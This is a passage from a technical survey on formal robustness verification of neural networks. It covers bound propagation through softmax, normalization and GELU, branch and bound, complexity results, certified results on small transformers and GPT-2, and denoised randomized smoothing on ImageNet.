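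Later methods bound softmax as a whole. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) gives a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound for each softmax output. A convex function lies above all its tangent planes, so any tangent plane to the lower bound is itself a valid linear lower bound, which an ordinary bound-propagation tool can use directly. On three attention models for handwritten digits, with 500 test images, all three linear versions of these bounds verified significantly more images than the older linear bounds. GaLileo (Yunruo Zhang et al., 2024) constructs linear bounds for functions of several variables, including softmax.

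These methods bound the shares first and only then work out what the bounds imply for the margin. *Vertex-Softmax* reverses the order. By the time a verifier reaches a softmax, it can summarize the effect of everything downstream with one coefficient c_j per token, which is the value of that token along the direction that matters for the margin. The values move too, but the shares are never negative, so the verifier can safely use the lowest possible c_j. What remains is to find

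$$\min\ \frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j},\qquad y_j=e^{s_j},$$

where each score s_j can be anywhere in its interval.

Suppose there are three tokens, c = (−1, 1, 2), and each exponentiated score y_j lies between 1 and 2. A share is smallest when its own y is 1 and the others are 2, which gives 1/5 = 0.2, and largest when its own y is 2 and the others are 1, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. Bounding the shares separately gives a lower bound of −0.5 + 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 on the c-weighted sum of shares. Requiring the shares to add up to one improves this to 0.2, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. No scores in this range produce those shares, because a first share of 0.5 requires both other values of y to be 1, which makes the remaining shares 0.25 each. The true minimum is 0.25.

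The exact answer does not require a search over every combination of scores. Call the ratio F. Its derivative with respect to y_i is (c_i − F) divided by the sum of all the y_j. Raising y_i therefore lowers F if c_i is below F, and raises F if c_i is above it. At the minimum, every token with a coefficient below F must be at the top of its interval and every token with a coefficient above F at the bottom. Once the tokens are sorted by coefficient, the solution puts the first m of them at the top and the rest at the bottom, for some m from 0 to K, where K is the number of tokens. This leaves K + 1 candidates:

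| Tokens at the top of their interval | y | Value of F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.67 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (2, 2, 1) | 0.40 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 2) | 0.67 |

For 128 tokens, a verifier checks 129 candidates instead of 2¹²⁸ corners, and it can find the best one with a sort and a single pass.

The exact solver is also faster than the relaxations. In a test on synthetic attention rows of 128 tokens, *Vertex-Softmax* reports that the solver took 0.08 seconds, compared with 2.0 for a version of the 2023 convex bounds, and gave a tighter average lower bound on the margin (−0.53 compared with −0.67). The comparison with GaLileo is less reliable because its original code is not public. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, who devised the solver, wrote their own version of GaLileo, which took 1.8 to 19.2 seconds per trial, while the solver took less than 0.1.

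Better bounds for different operations can be combined. Liu and colleagues tested this on a three-layer sentiment classifier at a fixed radius. The convex softmax bounds improved the lower bound on the margin by 1.2%, BuFFeT improved it by 0.5%, and the two together improved it by 1.6%. The gains nearly add up because the convex bounds tighten the softmax and BuFFeT tightens the products before it. The gains are small, which suggests that most of the looseness in that model comes from elsewhere.

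### Normalization

Layer normalization, leaving aside its learned gain and bias, computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)_i=\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}},$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the token's own numbers and ϵ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so linear bounds pass through it without loss. The division is harder. A verifier can bound it in steps (squares, a sum, a square root, a reciprocal and a product), but the numerator and the divisor depend on the same numbers, and separate bounds lose that connection.

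An extreme case is a token with only two numbers, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, each of which can move by up to 0.5. The first number minus the mean equals (x₁ − x₂)/2, and so does the standard deviation. Both lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The first normalized value is therefore always 1, apart from the tiny effect of ϵ. A verifier that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets a range from 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33 to 1.5/0.5 = 3.

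*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* recovers some of the loss by using the fact that the d normalized numbers average zero and their squares add up to at most d, so none can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value. In the two-number example, this cuts the upper bound from 3 to 1. For GPT-2 small, with 768 numbers per token, the limit is about 28. This is far above a typical normalized value, which is around 1, but it stops the bounds from growing without limit through the layers.

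Several verifiers skip the division:

- Shi and colleagues removed the variance from the normalization layers of the transformers they trained, which turned each layer into a linear map. They report tighter bounds and comparable accuracy.
- Liu and colleagues did the same in the standard transformers they trained.
- *Vertex-Softmax* uses one-block image models, not deep transformers with layer normalization.
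- Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, keeps the trained weights of GPT-2 but applies the perturbation to tokens that the model has already normalized. The resulting certificate covers a ball around those tokens, not around the input of the layer.

A proof about a network without the division does not carry over to a network that has it, so for the first two, the certified network is a slightly different kind of transformer. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) propagated bounds through a small transformer with standard softmax and layer normalization, which its exact solver could not handle. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* keeps the division for BERT-tiny and GPT-2, but for layers after the first, its reported results depend on an error term that it estimates from samples and multiplies by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A sampled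 estimate can be too small, so those results are not proofs. The paper also gives a proven bound for the error term, but that bound is looser.

### Smooth activations and splitting

GELU multiplies its input by the normal distribution function Φ, so GELU(x) = xΦ(x). Like ReLU, it maps one number to one number, and a verifier can bound it between two lines over any known interval. Between −1 and 1 the curve bends upward, so the line joining its ends, approximately 0.5x + 0.34, lies above it, and the tangent at zero, 0.5x, lies below it. The verifier can use these lines as it used the lines for ReLU.

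Splitting helps less than it does for ReLU. Cutting the interval at zero shrinks the gap between the lines from 0.34 to about 0.08 on each side, and further cuts shrink it more but never close it. A smooth curve also has no kink that provides a natural place to cut, so the verifier has to choose one.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes such a method, GenBaB. It first runs linear bound propagation and starts splitting only if that fails to prove the property. It can split the input interval of any nonlinear operation at a chosen point, including operations with several inputs or outputs, such as products. Halving the interval for q halves the error of a query-key product at the centre of each half, from r² to r²/2. But a single attention score in GPT-2 small contains 64 products, and splitting each one once would create 2⁶⁴ cases.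 Branch and bound on attention is therefore practical only if a few well-chosen splits are enough.

### The parts of newer language models

The pretrained transformers in these studies are BERT-tiny, TinyBERT and GPT-2. Many recent language models use other components, which the rules above cover to different degrees.

**Rotary position embeddings** rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by angles that depend only on the token's position. If the attacker cannot move tokens to other positions, the angles are constants and the rotation is linear, so linear bounds represent it exactly. Plain intervals lose precision because a rotated box no longer lines up with the axes. If the attacker can insert or delete words, the angles change, and the verifier has to treat each possible shift as a separate case.

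**RMSNorm** divides each number in a token's vector by the square root of the vector's mean square, without subtracting the mean first. A verifier can bound it with the same steps as layer normalization, which again ignore the connection between numerator and divisor. Each normalized number is at most √d in absolute value, instead of √(d − 1).

**Gated activations** multiply the output of a smooth curve by a second linear branch. A verifier can bound the curve with two lines and the product with the planes from Shi and colleagues. If the two factors lie in intervals with half-widths r_a and r_b, the bound on the product has an error of r_a·r_b at the centre for every hidden unit, in addition to the error from bounding the curve.

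**Top-k expert routing** is the exception, because no pair of lines can closely follow the jump in output when the router switches experts. The verifier has to use bounds on the router's scores to rule experts out. Suppose the router picks one expert, and the score bounds are 2 to 3 for expert A, 1.8 to 2.2 for expert B and 0.5 to 1 for expert C. C can never be chosen, so the verifier bounds the outputs of A and B and keeps a range that contains both. If the router picks two experts out of eight, there can be 28 choices for each token in each such layer, so the computation stays manageable only if the verifier can prove that most choices never change. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that an attention head keeps attending most to the same token by bounding the difference between two scores directly instead of comparing separate intervals. Applied to a router, this test would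 prove that the chosen experts stay the same whenever the margins between their scores are large enough.

### The limit of score intervals

The K + 1 candidates give the exact minimum over the score box. A sound lower bound must hold for every set of scores in the box, including the one that attains this minimum, so no sound method that uses only the coefficients and the score intervals can return a higher bound. In the example with c = (−1, 1, 2), proving more than 0.25 requires information that the intervals leave out.

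One such piece of information is how the scores move together, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. If an attacker can only shift all three scores in the example by the same amount, the shares stay at one third each and the true minimum is 0.67, even though the three intervals are unchanged.

Interval bounds also lose the connection between a token's score and its value. Suppose there are two tokens. The first has an exponentiated score between 1 and 2 and a value between 0 and 0.5. The second has an exponentiated score of 1 and a value of 1, both fixed. From the intervals alone, the worst case is a score of 2 with a value of 0 for the first token, which gives an output of 1/3. But if the attacker controls a single number that raises the score and the value together, the score is 1 whenever the value is 0, and the true minimum is 1/2. If that number instead raised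 the score while lowering the value, the minimum would be 1/3. The intervals are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only intervals must return 1/3 for both. Ataei uses an argument of this kind to prove that any substantially more accurate bound must couple scores with values.

The rows of an attention layer are also connected, so a verifier that minimizes each row separately can combine worst cases that no single input produces.

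Ataei's certificate adds variables for the products of attention weights and token changes, and links them through constraints on a matrix. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius, while the error of interval-based bounds shrinks only in proportion to the radius. On GPT-2 small it was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN for every attention head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The comparison covers one head at a time, read along one direction, and not the output of the whole model.

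Ataei also disagrees with *Vertex-Softmax* about which step is hard. Softmax is easy when the scores lie in a box, as the K + 1 candidates show, but the map from tokens to scores is hard. Ataei proves that if a query and a key can both vary within boxes, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens and fixed values. When the score between the query and the key can vary by an amount between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. If the query is fixed, or if the attacker can only choose replacement words from explicit lists, Ataei gives an efficient algorithm that computes the worst case for a single head to any desired accuracy.

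## How large are the networks that white-box verifiers have certified?

Ataei's hardness result covers a single attention head, but exact verification is also hard for whole ReLU networks. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, and proved that the problem it solves is NP-complete. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve those puzzles quickly.

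### Complete verification and its worst case

A simplified version of the proof needs only one hidden layer. The 3-SAT puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true", and is satisfied if at least one holds. Solving the puzzle means deciding whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause.

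Let each input xᵢ range from 0 to 1, with 1 standing for true, and write "x₂ is false" as 1 − x₂. For a clause with conditions a, b and c, the network computes

$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-c),$$

which is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. The network also computes a penalty xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) for each variable, which is zero when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Its output F is the sum of the clause values minus the sum of the penalties. F reaches m only if every clause value is 1 and every penalty is 0, and in that case the inputs are a solution to the puzzle.

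Proving that F stays below m for all inputs between 0 and 1 therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with only 500 ReLUs. Every known algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, and a verifier that always finished in polynomial time would imply P = NP.

The theorem concerns the hardest networks to verify, and trained networks can be much easier. Katz and colleagues verified properties of ACAS Xu, a set of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs.

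Most modern complete verifiers use branch and bound:

1. Compute a fast lower bound on the margin over the whole input set. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, run an attack. If it finds a counterexample, the property is false.
3. If neither step settles the question, pick a ReLU whose input could have either sign and split the problem into two cases, one for each sign.
4. Bound each case, drop the ones that are proved, and keep splitting the rest.

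The two-neuron example from the previous section, with the constant 2.5, shows why splitting can take fewer steps than listing every case. The margin is 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), and the linear bound for the whole input set is −0.5. Splitting on z₁ gives a bound of 0.5 when z₁ is negative, which settles that case. When z₁ is positive, the bound is still −0.5, so the verifier splits on z₂ and gets a bound of 0.5 in both cases. It settles three cases instead of four.

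Each split also adds a constraint that can tighten the bound. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, subtracting βz₁ from the margin cannot raise it for any β ≥ 0, so the minimum of this difference over the whole input set is still a sound bound. For example, the minimum of x₁ + x₂ over the input set is −2. Since z₁ = x₁ + x₂, choosing β = 1 raises the bound to 0 in the case z₁ ≥ 0. The β in the name α,β-CROWN refers to these multipliers. Kaulen and colleagues list other refinements in the tool, including cutting planes, which are constraints that link several neurons. A method added in 2025 discards parts of the input set that cannot contain a counterexample. The tool's developers report that this method cut problem size and running time by more than half on networks that certify the stability of a controller.

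Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so a computer a thousand times faster may handle only ten more of them. The number of undecided neurons depends on the input set as well as the network. When the radius is very small, most ReLU inputs keep the same sign, so even a large network can be easy to verify.

Exact methods reach their limit much earlier on transformers. The exact solver of Uddin and colleagues cannot handle softmax, so they built a transformer with threshold gates in its place. They asked the solver to prove a claim for all token sequences at once, with and without a small amount of noise on the embeddings, and allowed 300 seconds per query:

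| Network | Without noise | Noise of up to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 wide, 1 head, 4 tokens | 32 s | 155 s |
| 8 wide, 1 head, 6 tokens | 40 s | 230 s |
| 8 wide, 1 head, 8 tokens | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| 12 wide, 1 head, 6 tokens | 31 s | timeout |
| 16 wide, 1 head, 6 tokens | 120 s | timeout |
| 16 wide, 2 heads, 8 tokens | timeout | timeout |

Branch and bound can handle real softmax by splitting ranges, but it is slow. *Vertex-Softmax* ran α,β-CROWN's branch and bound on small attention models with a limit of 600 seconds per instance, and the runs took 268 to 395 seconds on average. On a model with 4 tokens and width 16, at ε = 0.05, branch and bound certified 50.0% of inputs, while *Vertex-Softmax*'s exact softmax solver certified 62.5% in less than a tenth of a second per input. At twice that width and ε = 0.03, branch and bound certified 29.2% and the exact solver 50.0%.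 With unlimited time, branch and bound would overtake a fixed bound, but 600 seconds was not enough even on models this small.

### Why fast bounds loosen

Incomplete verifiers avoid exponential running time by accepting a loose bound. For ReLU networks, some of this looseness remains however well the verifier chooses its lines. If a ReLU's input can have either sign, the tightest convex region around that single ReLU is a triangle, formed by its two pieces and the line that joins its ends. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) studied how much a verifier could gain by using the full triangle for every neuron and solving the resulting optimization problem exactly. In experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years, on networks for handwritten digits and small colour images, the exact solution did little to close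 the gap between existing bounds and attacks.

The two-neuron example shows the cause. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLU inputs are 1, so both outputs are 1. The triangles, however, allow each output to be as high as 1.5. With the constant 3.5, this gives a margin of 0.5, whereas the true minimum is 1.5. Changing the slopes cannot help, because the triangles contain this impossible point. They leave out the fact that the two outputs can never add up to more than 2, which a verifier can use only by considering both neurons together. Cutting planes and splits provide this kind of information.

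Looseness also compounds with depth. Suppose, for illustration, that a layer turns bounds of half-width r into bounds of half-width 3r + r², where the factor 3 comes from the weights and r² from products such as those between queries and keys. Starting from 0.01, the half-width grows to 0.03, 0.09, 0.28, 0.93, 3.6, 24 and 650 over seven layers. Without the products, it would be 22 after seven layers. The squared term is negligible while the bounds are narrow but dominates once they are wide, so a verifier may work well on a few layers and then fail completely on one more.

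*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports such a collapse on a four-layer transformer that is only 8 numbers wide. The aim was to certify that an attention head keeps attending most to the same token when each input value moves by up to 0.005. Propagating bounds layer by layer certified 12.5% of cases at the third layer and none at the fourth, although 95% and 80% of cases, respectively, survived attacks. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gave error bounds of 1.15 after one layer, 10.7 after two and 125 after three, while the errors estimated from samples stayed below 0.07 even with a safety factor.

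Wider layers loosen a verifier's bounds because each unit sums more terms. If a unit adds up d terms, each with an error of up to r, the verifier has to allow for an error of d·r, although errors of random sign would typically add up to only about √d·r. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, as the width of small transformers increased from 8 to 128, the average gap between the upper and lower output bounds rose from 2.0 to 233, and the time per input rose from 0.4 to 54 seconds. The largest of these models had 265,000 parameters.

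Memory also limits network size. Backward bound propagation stores one coefficient for each pairing of a quantity to be bounded with a number in the layer it has reached. GPT-2 small uses 768 numbers per token, so eight tokens take 6,144 numbers, and bounding all of them against an earlier layer of the same size takes about 38 million coefficients. At four bytes each, this is 150 megabytes for the lower bounds alone. With 1,000 tokens it would be 2.4 terabytes, while the model's 124 million weights fit in half a gigabyte. A verifier can compute the coefficients in batches, which saves memory but not computation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* keeps only 128 of the 6,144 columns for GPT-2 small and puts the rest into an error term, which loosens the bounds. Branch and bound needs more memory to store bounds for every open case.

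### What the 2025 contest tested

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The organizers ran the remaining seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended benchmarks, which had fewer votes. Each benchmark is a set of instances, and each instance has its own network, property and time limit. The time limits in a benchmark can total at most six hours.

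The scores are a poor measure of how much the tools could prove, because the organizers scale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points. A tool that settles three instances out of a hundred still gets all 100 points if no other tool settles more. NeuralSAT and PyRAT finished second and third, behind α,β-CROWN.

The extended track included VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. At least four of the seven tools attempted it, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof is. VGG-16 has no attention layers, and if a property allows only a few pixels to change, the inputs to many of the ReLUs may stay on one side of zero, which would make the proof easier. One of the tools, NNV, also has a method based on conformal prediction, which scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. VNN-COMP scheduled its next contest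 for 24 and 25 July 2026, so the 2025 ranking may be out of date.

### Transformers certified so far

Research on certifying transformers uses much smaller networks than VGG-16. In 2020, Shi and colleagues certified sentiment classifiers with a few layers. In 2021, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues introduced DeepT in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*. DeepT represents the set of possible values as a zonotope, a kind of box that can be slanted. They reported average certified radii 28 times as large as those of the earlier method.

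Liu and colleagues ran the largest comparison in this line of work, testing BuFFeT on ten sentiment classifiers. Eight were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, each 512 numbers wide, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with four layers. The models correctly classified 81% to 83% of film-review sentences and about 91% of Yelp reviews. The researchers ran 140 tasks for each model, 1,400 in total. In each task, the verifier had to find the largest ℓ1 ball around one word's embedding within which it could prove that the model's answer stays the same. An ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes to the embedding's values.

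BuFFeT's advantage over the verifier of Shi and colleagues grew with depth. With one layer, the two performed similarly. With six layers, the optimized version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, and on TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. It did worse than the older method in only one case. These are the best cases, though, and the study reports radii, not the share of inputs certified at a fixed radius. The time for one task on the film-review data, on two GPUs, also rose steeply:

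| Model | Verifier of Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, optimized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 5.8 s |
| 2 layers | 0.17 s | 14.7 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.3 s | 281 s |

The older verifier took about 190 times as long on six layers as on one, and BuFFeT took about 170 times as long. Larger networks therefore take longer to verify even when the bounds stay tight enough to be useful.

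*Vertex-Softmax* gives certified accuracy instead of radii, on image classifiers with a single transformer block. It adds its exact softmax solver to CROWN and keeps the better of the two bounds for each rival class. For models 32 numbers wide with four attention heads, the results were:

| Images | ε | Accuracy without attack | Certified by CROWN | Certified with the exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
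| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 70.8% | 45.6% | 48.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.02 | 70.8% | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | 70.8% | 0% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | 0.005 | 34.6% | 12.6% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | 0.01 | 34.6% | 0.4% | 2.6% |

Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and ε = 0.02 is about five brightness levels out of 255. The exact solver more than doubles certified accuracy at that radius, but 86% of the images are still misclassified or uncertified. The results for greyscale CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, are even weaker, partly because the model classifies only about a third of the images correctly.

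The number of tokens matters less than the study's synthetic test suggests. On synthetic attention problems at ε = 0.02, the solver certified 18.0% of 600 trials with 4 tokens, 5.3% with 8, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. But on a trained model that used 49 tokens to distinguish zeros from ones, it certified 92.5% of correctly classified images at ε = 0.03, compared with 46.5% for CROWN. Trained models can have large margins, and an easy task leaves more room for loose bounds.

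### The results on GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* reports results for BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million parameters, and GPT-2 small, with 124 million. Most of them concern quantities inside the network: whether an attention head keeps attending most to the same token, how much attention a chosen group of tokens receives, and how spread out the attention is. A certificate for one of these quantities does not imply that the model's answer stays the same, since later layers could still change it. The paper also certifies final outputs, namely BERT-tiny's sentiment label and GPT-2's most likely next token. Throughout, every number in the embedding of every token can move by up to ε:

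| What stays the same | ε | Reported as certified | Survived attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top attention target, first layer of GPT-2 small | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| Top attention target, second layer of GPT-2 small | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| Top attention target, second layer of GPT-2 medium | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| BERT-tiny's sentiment label | 0.002 | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-2 small's next token | 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
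| GPT-2 small's next token | 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-2 small's next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Only the first row rests entirely on proven bounds. The others depend on the sampled error term from the previous section, and the paper has evidence that such estimates can fail. An earlier version multiplied the estimate for GPT-2's next token by 1.5, and attacks changed the token in two certified cases. The team raised the factor to 2, which removed both false certificates but lowered the rate at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%. The new factor was large enough for the attacks the team tried, but another attack could still succeed.

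The results on the small four-layer transformer raise a further doubt, because they seem to conflict with the paper's statement that attacks contradicted none of its certified results. At the fourth layer, with ε = 0.005, the method certified 85% of 40 cases, but attacks changed the outcome in 20%. If both percentages refer to the same 40 cases, at least two of the certificates are false.

The paper's headline figure for GPT-2 is 90% at ε = 0.002, but this compares the winning token with only the 19 other tokens that score highest on the original input. The figure is 40% when the comparison covers all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the paper reports results only for attention, at about 2,700 seconds per input.

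Liu and colleagues' models are therefore the largest transformers here with a proven certificate for the final answer. The widths they state imply that their six-layer model has about 9.4 million weights, not counting word embeddings. Mistral Large 4, with 1 trillion parameters, is about 100,000 times as large. Even if the GPT-2 results were proofs, the gap would still be a factor of 8,000, and that experiment used inputs only about eight tokens long.

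### Where white-box proofs are worth their cost

When a network is small enough to verify, a white-box proof gives a deterministic guarantee, apart from possible rounding errors, and requires no extra computation when the network is used.

White-box verifiers also handle ℓ∞ sets directly. Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 ball, which covers an ℓ∞ set only if it contains the set's corners. For a 28 by 28 greyscale image, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball with ε = 0.02 are 0.56 from the image in ℓ2 distance, a radius that smoothing can certify. For a 224 by 224 colour image, they are 7.8 away, about four times the largest radius that smoothing could certify with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies. Verifiers therefore have the greatest advantage on large images, but the networks used for those images are usually too large for them to certify.

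The property doesn't have to involve a class label. The contest's specification format can combine several input regions and output conditions, so it can express safety limits on a controller as well as robustness. CORA, which came fourth, can also analyze a network in a loop with the system it controls, such as a car that has to keep a safe distance.

Uddin and colleagues verified the effect of editing a network. They trained a two-layer softmax transformer, 64 numbers wide, and then blocked attention at chosen positions to remove one skill while keeping another. Using bound propagation, they proved that the edited model's final output shows the first skill gone and the second intact for all embedding changes up to a given size. The certified radius was 0.0091 for removal, and attacks first succeeded at 0.03. For the two claims about the kept skill, the certified radii were 0.0079 and 0.0098,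 and attacks first succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1. The true radii lie between these values, so the certified radii could be too low by as much as a factor of three to ten, depending on the claim. The skills were synthetic and had exact definitions, which Uddin and colleagues point out that harmful abilities in real models often lack.

They also proved that testing cannot replace a certificate here. For any finite set of test inputs, they can build an edited network that passes every test but keeps the forbidden skill in a narrow band between the test inputs. One of their examples passed at all 40,401 points of a test grid, yet the solver found an input where the skill survived. They found three such cases in 160 ordinary trained models with four or five inputs. The theorem covers deterministic tests that only query the model, so it does not rule out randomized methods such as smoothing.

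Verifiers can also prove properties of one part of a network that is too large to verify as a whole. Earlier research had labelled two attention heads in GPT-2 small's first layer, 0.1 and 0.10, as attending to an earlier copy of the same word. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* tested both on 60 sentences that repeat a name. At ε = 0.0005, it certified that head 0.10 keeps its top attention target in all 60 sentences, but could certify this for head 0.1 in only one. The result for head 0.10 relies only on the proven first-layer bounds. The result for head 0.1 may reflect loose bounds, real fragility or both, since an incomplete verifier cannot distinguish them.

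## How large are the networks that smoothing has certified, and how many queries does it take?

Smoothing has certified much larger transformers than white-box verifiers have, such as Llama 3.2, an open vision-language model. It has about 11 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the six-layer text classifier of Liu and colleagues. Certifying it required GPU time to run it on up to 1,000 noisy copies of each image, and a model that still behaves sensibly on noisy inputs. Image classifiers usually don't, so most of the work on large classifiers has gone into removing the noise before classification.

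### Removing the noise first

In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that had been trained only on clean images. The smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 4% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Adding a denoiser in front of the unchanged ResNet-50 raised this to 31%.

Training a denoiser only to reproduce the clean image pixel by pixel does not take the classifier into account, so Salman and colleagues also trained it to make the classifier give the cleaned copy the same answer as the original image. Doing this directly requires gradients through the classifier, and hence white-box access. For a classifier they could only query, they trained the denoiser against other public classifiers and hoped it would transfer. This worked on ImageNet, where the version with gradients reached 33%, only two points more. The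 gap was much wider on CIFAR-10, with 41% for the version with gradients and 20% for the one without at the same radius. They also put their denoisers in front of four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose weights they could not see.

At a radius of 1.0, however, the black-box version certified only 12% of ImageNet images, and the method needed a separate denoiser for each noise level σ.

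### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini and colleagues solved both problems in 2022 by using a denoiser that other people had already trained for a different purpose. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing noise. In training, it receives a clean image x mixed with Gaussian noise z,

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,z,$$

and has to recover x. The timestep t sets the mixture: a_t is close to 1 at the start, where the image is nearly clean, and close to 0 at the end, where almost nothing but noise is left.

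Smoothing uses x + σz, which has the same form up to a scaling factor. Dividing x_t by √a_t gives x plus noise of strength √((1 − a_t)/a_t), so the operator looks for the timestep at which

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-a_t}{a_t},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a_t=\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

The diffusion model takes pixel values between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so noise of σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes σ = 1.0. The matching timestep has a_t = 1/2. The operator multiplies the noisy image by √(1/2), about 0.71, passes it to the diffusion model with that timestep, and sends the output to the classifier. To change σ, the operator only has to look up another timestep.

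A diffusion model generates a picture by repeating its denoising step hundreds of times, but Carlini and colleagues run it only once on each noisy copy. At every step of the usual process, the model estimates the clean image and then mixes in fresh noise, which destroys some of the information the noisy copy still held about the original. The final picture is sharper, but the model has often invented the details, and the classifier then recognizes something that was not in the photograph. A single pass gives a blurrier image that is mostly faithful. The added noise causes the damage, so repeated steps can help if they add none. With a later sampling method that adds no noise, 35 runs of the diffusion model raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on images with σ = 1.0 from 35.8% to 53.8%, but each noisy copy then needs 35 times as much denoising computation.

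Diffusion models also denoised images better than networks trained for one noise level. Carlini and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, using the same classifier for both. The classifier's accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range.

### What this achieved on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined the diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT large, so every noisy copy passes through 857 million parameters. BEiT alone classifies 88.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. Carlini and colleagues ran the certification on 1,000 random test images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives certified accuracy in percent at each ℓ2 radius, with earlier results in the last two rows.

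| | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carlini and colleagues, σ = 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Salman and colleagues, black-box | | 31 | 12 | 4 | | |
| Best earlier classifier trained for noise | | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |

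These results are from 2022. Papers usually quote the best figure in each column, here 71.1%, 54.3%, 38.1%, 29.5% and 13.1%, but no single classifier achieves all of them. An operator has to choose σ before deployment. With σ = 0.25, the system classifies 82.8% of images correctly and certifies 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, but it can never certify a radius above 0.80 with 10,000 copies. With σ = 1.0, it certifies some images at a radius of 3.0, but it misclassifies two in five images even without an attack.

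Carlini and colleagues say their method is better than earlier ones up to a radius of 2 on ImageNet. Their comparison supports this at 0.5 and 1.0, but a 2021 ensemble of models trained to handle noise was ahead by 1.7 points at 1.5 and 0.9 points at 2.0. With 1,000 test images, chance alone can move such percentages by about three points, so the two methods are best treated as tied at those radii. At 3.0 the ensemble is clearly better. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model invents content when the noise is very strong.

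The number of copies may also matter. A radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0 requires a vote share of at least 99.87%. With 10,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, at most 3 copies can disagree. With the 100,000 copies that Cohen and colleagues used, about 100 can disagree, a share about three times as large. Images on which the smoothed model is only slightly more robust than required therefore fail at 10,000 copies.

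Newer smoothing methods do not always have higher certified accuracy. In a 2026 comparison by Lin and colleagues on ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the strongest established method was UCAN, from 2025, with certified accuracy of 58.9% at a radius of 0.5 and 50.1% at 1.0. The comparison left out diffusion denoised smoothing, which had reached 67.8% and 54.3% at the same σ three years before UCAN. The base classifiers differ, so the gap reflects the value of a strong pretrained classifier and denoiser more than differences between the smoothing methods.

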